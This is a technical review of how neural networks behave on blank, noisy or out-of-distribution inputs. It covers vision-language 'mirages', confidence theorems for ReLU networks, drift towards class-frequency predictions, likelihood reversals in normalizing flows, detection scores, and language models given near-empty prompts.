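# How neural networks behave on absent, synthetic or out-of-distribution inputs

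## Absent, synthetic and unfamiliar inputs, and why a network always answers

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training runs examples through the function and adjusts the parameters so that the outputs move closer to the desired ones. The training distribution is the range of those examples and how often each kind occurs. The trained network returns an output for any array of numbers of the right shape, whether or not it resembles the training examples. The array could encode a street scene, a black rectangle or static. This matters to engineers because cameras fail and files go missing. It matters to researchers because when the input does not determine the output, the output's content must come from something else, and an obvious candidate is what the network has learned.

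Sometimes the input is absent, as when a user sends an empty prompt, a microphone delivers silence, or a scan fails to attach to a question about it. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired an all-black image with the question "Where is the colon most prominent from this view?" and gave both to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba that takes images and text and writes text. The model placed the colon in the upper right quadrant. Researchers use the term "mirage" for this kind of confident description of an image that nobody supplied.

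Synthetic inputs are made artificially. The simplest is Gaussian noise, where each pixel's value is drawn at random from a normal distribution. Others include sentences with their words shuffled, and images whose pixels have been optimised to make one chosen unit in the network respond as strongly as possible.

An ordinary input can also lie far from the training data. Machine learning commonly relies on the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as training data, which Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A classifier trained only on cars, dogs, cats, aeroplanes and buses will eventually be given something else, such as a frog, and will assign it to one of those five classes.

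These kinds overlap, and whether an input is out-of-distribution (meaning the training distribution would rarely or never produce it) depends on the network as much as on the input. Noise is unfamiliar to most photo classifiers, but it is the normal starting point for a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that such a model turns fresh Gaussian noise into a picture by removing a little of it at each step. An unfamiliar input also isn't always content-free, meaning empty of information about the answer. A photograph of a frog contains plenty of information, though not about any class the network has.

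### Encoding absence

A network always needs an input, so whoever runs it has to put something in place of what is absent. This is usually a start token for a language model (a token is a word or a fragment of one, and the start token marks the beginning of a text), black or grey pixels for an image, or a row of zeros for sound. But these substitutes already mean something. In an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), black pixels on a car may just mean that the car is black. *VAEs in the Presence of Missing Data* (2020) points out that when zeros replace missing values, the network cannot distinguish a missing value from a true zero.

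*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) shows how far this can distort a result. The researchers blacked out square patches of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and tested them on a ResNet-50, an image classifier that slides small filters across a picture. With half of each picture gone, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. A photograph covered in black squares looks a bit like a crossword, so the classifier's response was arguably sensible, but it treated the squares as part of the image rather than as missing information.

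The same researchers then tried a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and handles each as a token, so experimenters can drop patches without leaving black squares. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. Retraining the ResNet on images with half their patches removed also reduced the problem, because black squares were then part of the training distribution. *Knockout* (2024) generalizes this method by randomly replacing inputs with a fixed placeholder during training, so that the network learns to treat the placeholder as "missing". Without such training, a test with a black image can't separate the effect of lost information from the effect of blackness. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that what works as an empty image depends on the model and its training distribution. An image that looks blank to a person may therefore not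 work as an empty input.

### From input to output

One run of a network from input to output is a forward pass. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, it goes roughly as follows. The program splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, for each one. A layer computes an adjustment from these vectors and adds it to them, the next layer does the same to the result, and so on through the stack. The running vector that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. At the end the network compares the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, which yields one score per token. The softmax function converts the scores z into probabilities:

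p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

No step in this sequence checks whether the input resembles the training data. Addition and multiplication work on any numbers, the exponential of any score is positive, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one, so the network always produces an output.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores, which might have served as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Its probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −10. If an unfamiliar input lowers every score by the same amount, the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top answer, does not change. The output also has no entry for "none of these" unless the designers include one.

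Language models run a forward pass for every token they write. A separate step picks one token according to the resulting probabilities and appends it to the text, then the network runs again on the longer text. Even stopping is an output, a special token that marks the end. With an empty prompt, the first probabilities reflect how training texts tend to begin, and every later pass has the tokens already written as input. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave sixteen open models nearly empty prompts, such as "Actually," or bare punctuation, without the role markers that normally frame a chat. Most of the resulting text was coherent and on a definite topic.

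### A default output in numbers

A model's default output is what it produces when its input does not determine the answer. An example with invented numbers shows what that output should be if the model has learned its training data well. The model is asked "What colour is the bus?", but the picture is missing. In training, this question came with three kinds of picture. The table shows how common each kind was and what a well-trained model answers when it sees one.

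| Picture | Share | "red" | "yellow" | "white" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red double-decker | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Yellow school bus | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| White coach | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| None (weighted average) | | 0.645 | 0.220 | 0.135 |

The figure for "red" in the last row is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.645. In general:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σ p(answer | question, image) × p(image | question)

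where the sum runs over the images that usually come with the question.

Training typically penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and this average gives the lowest mean penalty possible without the image. Over the three kinds of bus, that penalty is 0.89. It would be 1.10 if the model gave equal odds to the three colours, and 1.13 if it answered as though the double-decker were always there, because it would then be badly wrong about the other buses. With the pictures available, the penalty falls to 0.39. The difference, about 0.5, is how much the image can reduce the penalty once the question is known. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model that ignores images can come within exactly that amount of the lowest possible penalty. When the question alone largely determines the answer, the difference is small, and training does little to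 make the model use the image.

Real models do not necessarily average. If training never included a missing image, the training penalty does not define the right output for one, so Ahmed and colleagues have to assume that the model averages over likely images. They add that the result will approximate the answer for the single most likely image. In the bus example that approximation is poor (0.645 against 0.90), and it improves only as one kind of picture comes to dominate.

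The printed answer in this example leaves out two things that matter when interpreting experiments. A program that prints only the likeliest answer will print "red" and omit the remaining 0.355 of probability, so the reply looks more certain than the model's probabilities warrant. We also can't tell from the printed answer how the network reached 0.645. It could have represented a double-decker internally or stored only an association between the words "bus" and "red", and the output would be the same.

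If the question is also missing, the average covers every answer in the training set. This average is the optimal constant solution, the fixed prediction with the lowest average penalty for a model that ignores its input.

### Abstention comes from training

The table has no column for "I can't see a bus". No training picture came with that answer, so its probability is close to zero in every row and on average. Declining is an output that competes with the others. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) collected the tokens with which ten language models begin a refusal, including "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Unable". To abstain, a model must produce one of these instead of a token that begins an answer.

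Ahmed and colleagues tested how to train a model to decline questions when the image is blank or wrong. Before further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced a mirage on 72.4% of blank images in their development set. Training it on valid pictures with correct answers raised this to 100%. Adding blank images with a refusal as the target cut the rate on blank images to zero, but the model still answered 91.6% of the time when given a real picture of the wrong thing. Teaching it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid pictures did little, leaving the rate at 77.3% across all invalid inputs. Only training on both blank and wrong images brought the overall rate down to 6.1%, and the model then also declined 22.2% of questions with valid pictures.

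Training on wrong images alone had some effect on blank images too, cutting the blank-image rate to 21.8%. These ablations are mostly on one model, and the AI judge flagged more mirages than human annotators did, so the absolute rates are probably too high. But the judge's strictness is unlikely to explain a gap between zero and 91.6%.

Text-only models follow the same pattern. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained several versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. The version trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. The version trained on the label "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions gave that response more often as test questions became less familiar. Another version was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they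 were not tied to unfamiliar questions, and it did not give that response more often when test questions were less familiar.

They also used reinforcement learning to train models on four-option questions with a fifth option to abstain. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a blind guess averaged −1.75 points (a quarter of 2, minus three quarters of 3). On unfamiliar questions, the models guessed when abstaining also lost 3 points and abstained when there was no penalty for it.

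A system can decline without any of this if a separate program withholds the network's answers. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a method that rewards a model for abstaining with an external filter that withholds answers below a confidence threshold. With a good measure of confidence, 84.6% of the answers that the filter withheld would have been wrong, compared with 84.3% for the trained model. So a model with no abstention training can still contain information about when to abstain. The network behind the filter still answers every question, however. The comparison used factual questions in text, so it doesn't show whether confidence drops in the same way when an image is missing.

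### Three ways to read the outputs

People may describe a network's default outputs as part of its world model, a term with two senses. In the narrow sense, a world model is a network that predicts the next observation from past observations and actions, such as the next video frame after a turn of the steering wheel. In the broad sense, it is whatever a network has learned about how the world is arranged. The bus shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would belong to a world model in the broad sense, but they describe the pictures people ask questions about and may not accurately represent the buses on the road. Aboulalaâ makes the general point that no term in a language model's training objective refers to the world, so a high probability means that a continuation is typical of the corpus.

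Researchers can interpret behaviour on absent, synthetic and unfamiliar inputs in at least three ways. One is the training-average reading, in which the model returns whatever usually goes with the remaining context, as in the bus example. If this is right, outputs should follow training frequencies and change when that context changes. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions drifted towards a constant of this kind as inputs moved away from the training data. Adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network, were an exception.

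If the output is an artefact, training never constrained the function at this input, and the output depends on accidental features of the stand-in and the parameters. Replacing a black stand-in with a grey one should then change the answer for reasons unrelated to the question. The crossword predictions reported by Jain and colleagues are a clear example.

The remaining possibility is that the model supplies structured content itself, so that its internal activity resembles what a real input would have caused. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, saw no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of absent images and their descriptions of real ones. This is some evidence for that possibility, but a text generator working purely from word associations might write the same sentences. Settling the question requires examining the model's internal activity, for instance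 with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites this activity as a sum of a few directions, many of which people can interpret.

These readings can all be true of a single reply. Suppose someone sends the bus question with a black rectangle attached. The wording favours "red" because most buses in the training pictures were red. The black pixels may make "black" or "dark" slightly more likely, which a grey rectangle would not have done. Once the network has written "red", the word becomes part of the input, and the next few sentences may add an upper deck, a wet street and a queue at the stop, all consistent with one another.

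## Mathematical results on confidence and likelihood far from the training data

The training-average reading implies that a classifier should become less confident as its inputs become less familiar, because it falls back on the overall class frequencies. But a theorem about one of the most common kinds of network shows that confidence rises to 1 far from the training data. The theorem and most of the experiments that support the training-average reading are sound, but "far" means something different in each, and this difference largely determines which applies to a blank image or a noisy photograph.

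### Certainty along a ray

Each unit in a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network computes a weighted sum and outputs the larger of that sum and zero. A unit is on when its output is above zero. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies and adds, so its layers combine into a single affine map, f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a matrix and a is a vector. Switching a unit on or off changes V and a, so the input space splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own affine map.

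Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, follow a ray that starts at the origin, passes through an input x and continues through 2x, 3x and so on. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there. From that point on, the score of every class is a straight line in the multiplier t, and the class with the steepest line pulls away from the others. For almost every x there is some class k such that

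p(class k | tx) → 1 as t → ∞

Each row of a region's matrix V holds the slopes for one class, and the theorem requires that no two rows be identical in any region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. "Almost every" excludes the rare directions along which two leading classes have equal slopes.

Suppose class A scores 2t + 1 and class B scores t + 3 in the last region a ray enters. A's score minus B's is t − 2, so the softmax function gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−(t−2)).

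| t | Score of A | Score of B | Top class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | B | 0.88 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | tie | 0.50 |
| 5 | 11 | 8 | A | 0.95 |
| 12 | 25 | 15 | A | 0.99995 |

Confidence falls before it rises, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem only describes the far end of the ray. If the slopes were equal, say 2t + 1 and 2t + 3, the gap would stay at 2 and B's confidence would be 0.88 for every t.

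A common remedy for overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 10, the confidence at t = 12 drops to 0.73, but at t = 102 it is 0.99995. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique that operates on the classifier's output can identify these inputs.

Softmax is not the cause. The same paper proves that a radial basis function network, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, does the opposite. Its score for class k is

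fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where xₗ is a training example, αₖₗ is a learned weight and γ sets how narrow the bumps are. Far from every example all the bumps are close to zero, so all the scores are too, and softmax gives each of K classes a probability near 1/K. The proof includes a distance at which this happens. With ten classes, γ = 1 and total weights that differ by at most 10 between any two classes, every probability is within 0.01 of 0.1 once the input is about 2.2 units from the nearest training example. The ReLU result therefore comes from the shape of the function that produces the scores.

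Hein and colleagues also point out that their theorem does not directly cover images. Pixel values have a maximum, so multiplying a photograph by t gives a valid image only until its brightest pixel reaches that maximum. If the brightest pixel starts at 80% of the maximum, t can only grow to 1.25, which may be too little for the class scores to separate.

For images, they instead trained the network on batches that were half noise and penalised high confidence on the noise. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result. Networks trained this way were still confident on inputs close to the noise images. A stronger version searched near each noise image for the input on which the network was most confident, and penalised its confidence there. This reduced confidence on noise and on photographs from unrelated datasets, with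 similar accuracy on the original task.

Training on unfamiliar examples does not remove the limit at infinity. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, plotted the confidence of a small two-class network trained with outliers. Its confidence fell just outside the data and became high again further out. They propose adding a "none of these" class whose score depends on the squares of the network's final features, with positive weights, because a square eventually outgrows any straight line. If the one relevant feature grows like t, an extra score of 0.01t² overtakes class A's 2t + 1 just past t = 200, and "none of these" has the highest score from there on. The guarantee covers inputs far enough along the ray, but for unfamiliar inputs close to the training data, the method still depends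 on which outliers the designers chose for training.

### Drift towards the optimal constant solution

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang and colleagues found the drift towards the optimal constant solution on inputs that a deployed network might receive, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by new customers.

The best prediction without the input depends on the penalty used in training. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the logarithmic penalty of the bus example, let πₖ be the share of training examples with label k and qₖ the fixed probability that the model gives to that label. The average penalty is

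−Σ πₖ log qₖ = H(π) + KL(π‖q)

Here H(π) = −Σ πₖ log πₖ is the entropy of the labels, which does not depend on q. KL(π‖q) = Σ πₖ log(πₖ/qₖ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q equals π and positive otherwise. The best constant prediction is therefore q = π, the class frequencies in the training set.

For a model that predicts a number and pays the squared error, a constant guess c costs on average

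(1/N) Σ (yᵢ − c)² = Var(y) + (c − ȳ)²

which is lowest when c is the mean label ȳ. If the training labels are the ages 20, 30 and 70, the best constant is 40, an age that none of the people has. A model that predicts both a mean and a spread has as its best constant the mean and spread of all the training labels, and that spread is usually much larger than the one it predicts for a familiar input.

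Reverting to this constant gives a classifier low confidence only if its training classes were balanced. With ten equally common classes, confidence falls towards 0.1. But if 95% of the scans in a training set were healthy, a network that reverts completely will predict "healthy" with 95% confidence for a scan unlike any it was trained on.

Kang and colleagues tested for the drift on eight datasets with three kinds of penalty. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training set. A score of 0.5 meant the classifier could not tell the two sets apart, and 1 meant it always could. They also measured how far the network's predictions lay from the optimal constant solution. This distance shrank as the score rose, with few exceptions. In networks that predicted a spread, the spread grew, which rules out the simpler explanation that all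 outputs shrink towards zero.

The evidence is much stronger for images than for text. The study tested convolutional networks on corrupted photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, furniture, skin lesions and faces. For text, it tested only one transformer, DistilBERT, on Amazon reviews. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection could account for some of the drift towards the constant.

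In their proposed explanation, training adapts each layer's weight matrix to the directions in which the training inputs vary, which are few compared with the number available. An unfamiliar input produces activity that points partly in other directions, so multiplying it by the weights gives a smaller result. This shrinking compounds from layer to layer, so the activity in later layers comes mainly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input.

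An invented two-class example shows the effect on the output. Suppose 70% of training examples belong to class A, and the network's biases alone give A a probability of 0.70 (log-odds of 0.85). A clear picture of A adds 5 to those log-odds, and a clear picture of B subtracts 5. The network then gives A a probability of 0.997 for the first picture and 0.015 for the second. If corruption reduces the signal to a fifth of its strength, the probabilities become 0.86 and 0.46. With no signal left, both are 0.70.

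Kang and colleagues checked each step separately. In later layers, the activity shrank as rotation or noise increased, and less of it lay along the main directions of the weights. When they replaced the activity near the end of a network with zeros and computed the remaining layers, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. They also proved parts of this account for an idealised ReLU network. In that network, the bias depends only on the labels of the training examples nearest the decision boundary, so it matches the overall class frequencies if those examples are representative, which the proof does not guarantee.

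Two exceptions fit the mechanism. Adversarial digits produced larger internal activity than ordinary digits, and predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from faces, blur moved predictions towards the constant, but speckled "impulse" noise made the network predict higher and higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven skin texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noisy images were unlike the training data but strongly activated a feature the network relied on. A corrupted input can weaken the learned features or imitate one of them, and one cannot tell which from its unfamiliarity score.

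Designers can also choose the constant. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming the same class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant answer is to abstain. This network abstained more often as its inputs became less familiar. A standard classifier under the same rewards almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training.

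### What counts as far

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that the two conflicting results each hold in their own setting. Softmax outputs cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, normalisation layers limit internal activity, and with high-dimensional inputs a distant example may leave little except the biases to determine the output. A network that predicts an unrestricted number from a few inputs, without normalisation, has none of these limits and diverges.

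They illustrate the diverging case by training small networks on f(x) = x² for x between −3 and 3. Beyond x = 3, a ReLU network continues roughly along the tangent, 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36, and the error then grows without limit. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Networks of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, can diverge on both sides. A single GELU unit is flat on one side, but a trained network usually contains units that are flat on opposite sides. At x = 200, one such network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000, and it also diverged on the negative side.

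The limit on softmax outputs explains why a classifier cannot return a huge number, but it doesn't explain the conflicting results on confidence. The theorem of Hein and colleagues is about softmax classifiers, whose probabilities stay below 1 while the underlying scores grow without bound. For classifiers, the difference must come from normalisation or from how an input becomes unfamiliar.

Rashid and colleagues show that confidence can approach 1 only if the gap between the top score and every other score grows without limit. Layer normalisation prevents this by rescaling the activity caused by each input to a standard size, which keeps all later scores within fixed bounds. Batch normalisation rescales by statistics from the training data, so an extreme input remains extreme. Bounded scores can still produce high confidence, since a gap of 12 in a two-class network gives a confidence of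 0.99999.

However, Kang and colleagues found similar internal trends in networks trained with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation and with neither. A network without normalisation, the kind the theorem covers, can therefore drift towards the constant when someone rotates a digit. By the theorem, multiplying that digit's pixel values by a million would still almost always make the network nearly certain. Rotation changes the input's pattern but leaves its size roughly the same, while scaling increases its size without changing the pattern. In my example of A and B, scaling eventually makes the signal overwhelm the biases, while corruption weakens the signal until the biases dominate.

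Blank images, silence and ordinary noise all stay within the valid range of inputs, so the theorem hardly applies to them. An input of zeros need not produce the constant, even though the first layer then passes on only its biases. Kang and colleagues measured the effect of the biases near the end of the network. Earlier biases go through the remaining layers like any other activity, and nothing forces the result to match the class frequencies. A blank can also activate learned features, as when Jain and colleagues' classifier labelled black squares as crossword puzzles.

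Rocha and colleagues regard divergence and reversion as the same failure, because the network does not compute the rule that generated the data in either case. They think reversion may be more dangerous, since people are less likely to suspect a plausible average than an absurd number. This warning is fair for regression, but in a balanced classifier, reversion is visible as low confidence.

### Higher likelihood for foreign images

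Classifiers don't learn how common their inputs are. As a safeguard, Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 training a separate model to assign a probability density to every possible image, so that the system can decline to answer when the density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) and found that the density can be higher for images unlike the training data than for images like it.

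They mainly used Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a point z = f(x), which training encourages to follow a simple Gaussian distribution. The density of the image is then

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term corrects for how much the network stretches space around x. The researchers trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They report density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. The model scored 3.464 on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on the house numbers. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the average gap is about 3,300 bits in favour of pictures the model had never been trained on.

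A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing (1.833 against 2.958 bits per dimension). The reversal also appeared in two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five separately trained flows did not remove it. It was not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single flat colour received the highest densities, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. A density model may therefore rate a blank image, used as a content-free input, as more likely than any real photograph.

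### Density and typical sets

A model can assign high density to an image and still rarely produce one like it. For example, the density of a standard Gaussian distribution in 10,000 dimensions is proportional to exp(−r²/2) at distance r from the origin, so it peaks at the origin. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 10,000 squared random numbers, and these squares average 1, so samples lie near r = √10,000 = 100, nearly all of them between 97 and 103.

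The density at the origin is e^5000 times higher than at radius 100, yet samples practically never land near the origin because there is so little volume there. Moving from radius 100 to radius 50 raises the density by a factor of e^3750 but shrinks the enclosed volume by a factor of 2^10,000, or about e^6931, which far outweighs the increase in density.

The thin shell where the samples lie is an example of a typical set. Typical samples have a negative log-density close to the distribution's average, which is its entropy. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose testing for this directly. Given a batch of M inputs, their test accepts the batch as familiar if

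| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε

The test estimates H as the average negative log-density of the training set and sets ε by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out familiar data. It rejects inputs whose density is either too high or too low, so flat images and photos of house numbers no longer pass automatically.

For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of house-number batches of two images and all batches of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of familiar batches. It is weak on single images because individual densities overlap. It also flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs. A flow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR images almost the same range of densities as faces, and the average for the CIFAR images was even closer to the expected value than the average for the face test set. Larger batches cannot help in that case.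 Familiar data must have a matching average density, but very different pictures can have one too.

### Competing explanations

Typicality shows why high density is compatible with never being sampled, but it does not explain why house numbers in particular get high densities. In their 2018 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by variance. Suppose a one-dimensional Gaussian model has learned a variance of σ². For new data with the same mean and a variance of s², the average log-density is

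−½ log(2πσ²) − s² / (2σ²)

which rises as s² falls. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 and vary less. In the first colour channel their variance, summed over pixels, is 49.6 against 61.9. Fading photographs towards grey also raised their density, as this account predicts. The derivation for actual flows uses a rough approximation and covers only those that stretch space equally everywhere, though the reversal occurs in other models too.

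Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general argument. If foreign data come from a distribution Q, their average log-density under a model P is

−KL(Q‖P) − H(Q)

The first term penalises mismatch between the data and the model, and the second depends only on how varied the foreign data are. Even a model that fits its training data perfectly can therefore assign a higher average log-density to foreign data. If the training data have an entropy of 10, such a model gives them an average log-density of −10. Simpler foreign data with an entropy of 3 and a mismatch of 4 get −7.

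In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to images of house numbers, which makes them more varied but no more like animals or vehicles. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random familiar image above a random foreign one, which is 50% for guessing. In the original setting, density had an AUROC below 10%, so it ranked most pairs backwards. AUROC rose to nearly 100% once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01.

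The entropy formula is an identity, so it can't be wrong, but it doesn't explain why the mismatch is finite. If no house number could occur among the training photographs, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero and the mismatch would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this, and take the finite values observed in practice as a sign that poor model fit contributes to the ranking. Other researchers they discuss found that flows mostly learn generic properties of images that house numbers share, such as how neighbouring pixels relate. This finding is compatible with the entropy explanation, because the shared properties keep the mismatch small enough for the difference in entropy to decide the ranking.

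Stretching or compressing the space in which images are represented changes their densities, even though the images and their probabilities stay the same. Whether an image counts as low-density therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem cite work by Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh, who conclude from this that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee detection of out-of-distribution images.

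The reversal is also not universal. It seldom appears in tabular data, the subject of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026), so a result about small photographs may not hold for generative models in general.

### Detection scores

Practical detectors reduce an input to one number and compare it with a threshold. In the table, zₖ is the classifier's score for class k, h(x) is the activity in a late layer, μ꜀ is the average of that activity for class c, and Σ is the activity's covariance, which measures how it normally varies.

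| Score | Formula | Suggests an unfamiliar input when |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | maxₖ exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | low |
| Energy | −log Σₖ exp(zₖ) | high |
| Mahalanobis distance | min꜀ (h(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ꜀) | high |
| Similarity to stored examples | maxᵢ cos(h(x), h(xᵢ)) | low |
| Likelihood ratio | log p(x) − log r(x) | low |

Energy depends on the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.4, while scores of −8, −9 and −10 have one of 7.6. The ReLU theorem still applies to energy, though. Along the ray with scores 2t + 1 and t + 3, energy falls from −5.7 at t = 2 to −25 at t = 12, so the input looks increasingly familiar.

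Distance scores compare internal activity with that of the training examples. Rashid and colleagues note that Mahalanobis-type methods prevent unlimited confidence on data far from the training set. But these methods assume that the activity follows Gaussian distributions and need a separate threshold for each dataset, and in the paper's tests they were not competitive on realistic unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues describe a mechanism that may explain why top softmax probability can do reasonably well on such images. When corruption weakens the features, confidence falls too. Each score fails under different conditions, so a detector that works on corrupted photographs may miss an input with extreme values.

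A likelihood ratio subtracts the log-density under a reference model from the log-density under the original model. The reference can be a model trained on general images or a standard compression program. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the entropy of the out-of-distribution data cancels on average, leaving a comparison of how well the two models fit that data.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the likelihood reversal as a limit on density-based detection, despite likelihood ratios and several other corrections. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows usually detect out-of-distribution data better than fully trained ones, which suggests that better density modelling does not automatically improve detection. But stopping training early does not always work, since Nalisnick and colleagues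 found that their flow gave house numbers higher likelihoods than in-distribution images throughout training.

Kim and Yoon's method adds noise to an image, using more noise when the image's features are less similar to those of stored training examples, and then measures the density of the result with a flow. They report that this restored the expected ranking across ten pairs of datasets. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. The flow was therefore mainly measuring the amount of noise, and most of the information about familiarity must have come from the feature comparison, which used a separate network trained on a large image collection.

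Distance from the training data can also be the wrong quantity to measure, because an input far from every example can still have a determined answer if the model has learned the right rule. Rocha and colleagues tested models on a mathematical wave pattern whose rule the training data partly determined. A model that recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of distant questions. Groups of ordinary networks gave confident wrong answers to those questions, while distance-based scores rated the same questions as the most uncertain.

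### From idealised networks to large transformers

Large transformers do not meet several assumptions of the theorems. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, and many use GELU units, so the network is not piecewise affine. Layer normalisation or a close variant usually bounds the final scores, which prevents confidence from approaching 1 through scaling alone. A user of a language model also cannot scale the input, because each token selects a fixed vector from a finite list. An unfamiliar prompt is an unusual sequence of familiar tokens, and neither theorem defines how far such a sequence is from the training data.

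Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers inherit the extrapolation limits of simpler networks, since every block contains a small feed-forward network of the same type. But in designs that normalise the activity just before that network, its inputs stay within a bounded range and may never reach the outer regions where divergence occurs. Their broader point still holds, because a network can be bounded everywhere and still apply the wrong rule to an unfamiliar input.

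The proofs about reversion cover binary classifiers with ReLU units and an idealised form of training, and DistilBERT is small by current standards. If the result extended to language models, a model that reverted completely would write a random mixture of common words and punctuation, because the optimal constant solution for next-token prediction is the frequency of each token in the training text. However, Kwon and Zou's nearly empty prompts mostly produced coherent text on definite topics. Either such prompts are not far from the training data in the relevant sense, or language models fall back on something more structured than a single constant.

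## Experiments with language models given almost no text

Kwon and Zou gave sixteen language models nearly empty prompts that named no topic and set no task. They used 36 prompts, six in each of six styles: conversational openings ("Well," or "Anyway,"), introductions to reasoning ("Let's think step by step."), punctuation alone, statements ("I want to learn about something."), questions ("Shall we explore something?") and the first words of a research summary ("This study analyzes"). For each sample, a program picked a prompt at random and a model continued it for up to 4,096 tokens. The models came from four families and had 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each generated 16,000 samples, for a total of 256,000.

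GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models tested, then assigned each text a category and a subcategory in its own words. The researchers dropped the 3.8% of samples that it could not label. A model might be biased when it labels its own family's writing, so they had models from Google and Anthropic relabel 32,768 samples. All three labellers chose the same category for 63% of these, and the contrasts between families were similar with each labeller.

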